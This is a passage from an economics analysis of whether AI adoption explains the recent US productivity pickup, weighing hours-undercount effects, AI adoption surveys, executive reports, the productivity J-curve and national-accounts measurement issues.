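Some of the pickup could come from undercounting hours worked. Once a year BLS corrects the job count in its payroll survey, the main source for hours, using state unemployment-insurance records. Fleming explains how this could remove people who are working. Many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcount they give BLS, because doing so carries no risk, but leave them out of unemployment-insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The annual correction then lowers the job count while GDP still includes what those workers produce, so measured output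 per hour is too high.

A constant undercount of hours would raise the level of productivity but not its growth rate. To explain a pickup of 0.7 points a year, the missing share of hours would have to rise by about 0.7 points every year, equivalent to more than a million additional uncounted jobs a year. Fleming thinks the problem may have grown in 2024 and 2025 but doesn't estimate its size.

The correction that BLS published in early 2026 raised productivity growth in 2024 by 0.2 points. Even if every job it removed belonged to an unauthorized immigrant who was still working, it overstated that year's growth by no more than about that much. Earlier corrections may have added to the error. But the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) inferred from the industries where jobs were revised away that the correction process was removing only a few unauthorized workers. It thought the main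 problem was that BLS was not surveying a representative sample of firms.

A much larger number, 3.6 million, sometimes comes up here. It is how many more net job gains the payroll survey showed than the household survey from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024. In *How Much Does Immigration Data Explain the Employment-Gap Puzzle?*, Audoly and Xing (2025) compared this gap across industries with estimates of undocumented employment and concluded that other factors had probably contributed too. The gap does not measure missing hours. The payroll survey has the higher count, so if the household survey were more accurate, BLS would have counted too many hours and understated productivity.

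The undercount is also a better explanation for some years than for others. Net unauthorized immigration peaked around January 2024, then fell steeply and had turned negative by February 2025. New arrivals take some time to find work, so the number of uncounted workers probably grew fastest in 2023 and 2024. If it then began to shrink, the undercount would have made productivity growth in 2025 look slower than it was.

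## The case that AI's gains come late or go unrecorded

AI could be useful despite the weak evidence of it in the productivity figures. Firms may not yet use it deeply enough to change national output, in which case the gains should eventually appear in the figures. Output may also have risen in ways that statisticians fail to record, and those gains might never appear.

### How widely and how deeply firms use AI

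The lowest adoption figures come from a survey that the Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked whether a firm had recently used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. In November the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A shop that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. From December 2025 to May 2026 the share stayed between 17% and 20%, though it was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

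Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the Census survey with a survey of workers and the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | October 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
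| Workforce employed at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

The measured rate of AI adoption depends heavily on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 210. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% when counting firms but 70% when counting workers. US employment is similarly concentrated in large firms, as those with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

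Allen thinks these differences in who is counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting firms by employment closes only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in a special supplement to the Census survey used AI. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, still far below 78%. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, and a list probably reminds people of uses that a general question does not. Senior managers may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

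The St. Louis Fed economists argue that the old Census question understated how quickly AI spread. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. If the same ratio held in the US, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, 34% would have used it for any purpose. Only half that many firms reported using AI in response to the new question, so the European ratio may not apply well to the US, but the 10% from the old question is clearly poor evidence of slow adoption.

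The evidence that use is shallow is stronger. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. Allen reports that only 12% of workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's November 2025 survey had used generative AI every day in the previous week. Fleming cites MIT research showing that fewer than 6% of large companies outside the technology sector had deeply integrated AI into their processes in 2025, compared with 50% of large technology companies. Nearly half of the non-technology companies had a project at an advanced pilot stage. Such a firm counts as an adopter but has little reason to expect higher output yet.

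### What executives report

Central banks and universities surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Of these executives, 89% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. In the US, 91% did. The researchers assigned a value to each answer, such as 2.5% for a small gain and 7.5% for a large one, and calculated an average gain of 0.29%. The US average was no higher, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with a pickup in productivity growth of about 0.7 points.

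Counting "no impact" as zero could hide gains too small for an executive to notice. If the 91% had each gained half a percent, the US average would be almost half a point higher. That would bring it closer to what workers' reported time savings imply, though still well short.

US executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over the next three years, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is roughly the size of the whole pickup in productivity growth. They forecast their own sales and employment fairly accurately a year ahead, which is some reason to take this forecast seriously, but they have no such record of predicting the effects of a new technology.

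Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 US executives about AI's effects in two ways. When asked directly, executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by 1.7% at smaller firms and 2.1% at firms with 500 or more employees. They also estimated its effects on revenue and employment, which give an implied figure:

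*implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI*

This came to only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delay, along with quality improvements that have not yet brought in revenue. Staff may finish tasks faster but still spend much of their time learning the tools. They note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to the implied gains they expect for 2026, which average 1.8%. This is weak support because the same executives made the 2026 forecast. If they are too optimistic about AI, both numbers will be too high.

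These gains probably don't hold across the economy, though if they did, even 0.6% in one year would account for most of the pickup. They were largest at firms that adopted AI to improve products or reach customers, and some of those firms' new revenue may have come from competitors. Revenue taken from competitors raises one firm's productivity without raising the country's.

Public companies also talk about AI's benefits mostly in the future tense. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) searched 490,000 transcripts of executives' earnings calls with investors for sentences about productivity and used a language model to classify them by topic and tense. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these sentences mentioned AI. Around 95% of the AI sentences referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the others. Executives have good reason to promise investors future gains,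 so the high share is unsurprising. The lack of change in this pattern between 2023 and 2025 is more telling, because companies already getting large gains from AI would presumably want to report them.

### Why the gains could take years

Electricity also took a long time to raise productivity. Edison developed commercial electric lighting in 1879, but the strong productivity gains came between 1920 and 1940, according to Daly's speech for the San Francisco Fed. At first, many factories only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. Larger gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor around the work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and the gains appeared about a decade later.

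Aakash Kalyani, one of the economists behind the earnings-call study, said technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. A lag of only three to five years for AI "would be a huge change", Kalyani told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*. AI might well spread faster than electricity because firms can start using it without rewiring a building, but they still have to reorganize work around it. If AI drafts a contract in minutes but a manager takes a week to approve it, the client gets it barely any sooner.

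The length of the lag also depends on the kind of AI. According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, who helped develop the theory of the productivity J-curve, thinks that today's figures may reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to matter. This would fit a productivity pickup that began before ChatGPT. But the industry comparisons that support an AI effect mostly measure recent adoption, so they don't show whether older systems contributed.

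### The productivity J-curve

A delay can also distort the productivity figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, note that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI requires a lot of intangible investment, because firms have to train people and redesign how they work. The accounts record the cost of this effort but usually not the lasting asset it creates.

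Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves 3 of them to redesign its work around AI, and the redesign is worth 3 units. Recorded output falls to 97, although the firm still produces 100 units' worth of value. If the same 3 people had built a new office, the accounts would have counted the building as output.

The next year the redesign is finished, and all 100 workers return to production and make 106 units, so recorded output rises by 9 units. Of these, 3 are the recovery from the earlier dip. Suppose another unit is the yearly return on the redesign, which is now a piece of capital like a machine. Only the remaining 5 units are a gain in efficiency. Recorded TFP rises by about 9%, while true TFP rises by about 5%.

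The error therefore reverses over time. Write *R* for the stock of unrecorded capital, *I* for new investment in it, *r* for the stock's share of costs and *i* for the investment's share of full output. If the firm's recorded inputs stay constant:

*recorded TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ r × g(R) − i × [g(I) − g(Y)]*

Early on, *I* grows much faster than output and *R* is still small, so recorded growth is too low. Later, *I* levels off while the stock, now larger, keeps growing, so recorded growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

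Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US TFP would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 if official statistics had counted the intangible investment that accompanied computers and software. An earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. The two figures imply that official TFP growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. AI's effect at that time was "small but growing". Syverson adds in the Economic Innovation Group essay that such understatement can last well over a decade.

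The J-curve does not by itself explain the pickup. If firms are still in the early stages of investing in AI, recorded growth should be lower than true growth, so something else must have raised the official figures. Brynjolfsson's claim, reported by Ma, that the "harvest phase" has begun avoids this problem, but it implies that some recent TFP growth is a return on earlier, uncounted investment. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that most firms still use generative AI in only a few parts of their business.

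### What the national accounts miss

Most firms rent AI rather than own it. Subscriptions, services and training make up about 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones, according to Baslandze and colleagues. The national accounts generally treat these purchases as intermediate inputs, which a business uses up in making something else, and GDP counts only final output. Suppose a firm that prepares households' tax returns spends $1,000 on AI and files the same returns at the same prices. Its value added falls by $1,000, its AI supplier's rises by about as much, and GDP stays the same. GDP rises only if the firm does more or better work.

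This rule does not bias national productivity in either direction, because a tool that adds nothing to final output has not made the country more productive. But as Soto and colleagues point out, it makes AI's contribution hard to trace, because the gains appear in whichever industries use the tool. Errors in the price of AI also largely cancel out when one domestic business sells to another. If statisticians miss a fall in that price, they understate the supplier's real output but overstate the customer's value added by a similar amount, because they also understate how much AI the customer used. As in the J-curve problem, treating AI as a running cost understates output only when the spending creates something lasting, such as trained staff.

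Services sold to consumers are a more likely source of error. The research organization RAND lists service output, along with quality improvements and new goods, among the main difficulties in measuring productivity. If a translator uses AI to halve the price of a translation and does twice as many, revenue stays the same. The accounts show output doubling only if the price index used to adjust revenue reflects the price cut. Otherwise, the gain goes unrecorded. The bias can also go the other way. If a company replaces good telephone support with a poor chatbot and charges the same price, the index may miss the decline in quality, which would make output look higher than it is. Soto and colleagues describe the distortion from falling prices but don't estimate its size.

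Serdar Ozkan, another of the economists behind the earnings-call study, suggested to Lichtenberg that AI could make its own gains invisible. Once anyone can produce marketing materials or animations at almost no cost, they become more abundant and less valuable. As with the translations, the gain is missing from the statistics only if the price index doesn't capture the fall in price. But abundance can also limit measured growth without any measurement error. GDP weights growth in each product by how much people spend on it, so a product that becomes nearly free soon counts for little. And if every company makes better advertisements, they may mostly cancel one another out, in which case statistics showing little change would be accurate.

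GDP doesn't count consumers' free use of AI. According to Allen, about half of the working-age people in the worker survey used generative AI outside work in November 2025. If 100 million people each got $25 a month of benefit they didn't pay for, the total would be $30 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. Leaving this out understates how much people benefit, but it hardly biases business productivity, which is meant to cover only what businesses sell. The bias is probably slightly downward, because AI companies employ people to run services that bring in no revenue from these users.

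### Testing the argument

These errors can hide a new AI effect only if they have grown. Suppose the accounts have always understated productivity growth by half a point a year. True growth would then have risen from 2.0% to 2.7%, instead of from 1.5% to 2.2%, and the pickup would still be 0.7 points. To hide an AI effect of 0.3 points, the understatement would need to have grown from 0.5 to 0.8 points since 2022. This might mean, for example, that the price indexes now overstate annual inflation by 3 points for consumer services worth a tenth of output, with no such error before. That is possible, but it is a large mismeasurement to assume without evidence from actual prices.

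Economists tested a similar argument about the productivity slowdown after 2004, which some blamed on a failure to count smartphones, search engines and other digital products. Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) found that the slowdown was no worse in countries that used or produced more information technology. Estimates of the internet's uncounted value also fell far short of the roughly $2.7 trillion a year in missing output. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016) found that errors in measuring computer hardware had been large before the slowdown too. Correcting them made the measured slowdown in labor productivity larger, because the US had produced more of that hardware before the slowdown.

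Neither result rules out larger errors with AI, which affects many services whose output is hard to measure. The results also don't contradict the J-curve, which concerns investment inside firms rather than benefits to consumers. But the J-curve estimates leave most of the earlier slowdown unexplained. Labor productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after 2004, and an understatement of 0.3 points could account for at most a fifth of that. The true share would be smaller because growth before 2004 was also understated.

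The J-curve is harder to test with national data because both slow and fast growth can fit it. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI is having no effect, while Brynjolfsson interprets fast growth as a sign that earlier investments in AI are now producing gains. A useful test therefore needs data on investment or individual firms.

The size of any J-curve effect depends on how much firms are investing. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median firm expected to spend about $260 to $360 per employee on AI in 2026, less than 0.2% of what the average US worker produces in a year. If firms also spent ten times that amount on redesigning work, and had built up to that level over three years, recorded growth would be too low by about half a percentage point a year. If they spent only as much on redesign as on AI, the error would be about 0.05 points. The median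 doesn't reflect the few firms that spend heavily, so the national figure could be higher. Still, evidence that redesign costs about as much as the tools would count strongly against a large J-curve effect in these years.

Another reason for doubt is that capital input has grown more slowly than it did in 2013–19, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Capital per hour could still have grown faster, because growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 points a year. CSIS considers the slowdown in capital input hard to reconcile with large investment in labor-saving technology, unless the data badly undercount intangible capital. Supporters of the J-curve believe there is such an undercount, but low recorded capital growth is not itself evidence of one.

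The clearest test would follow individual firms. If AI's gains come late, firms that reorganized early around it should at first be less productive than similar firms, because some of their staff are busy with the redesign, and then overtake them. If they were still no more productive than those firms several years later, the redesign would look like an ordinary expense rather than an investment.
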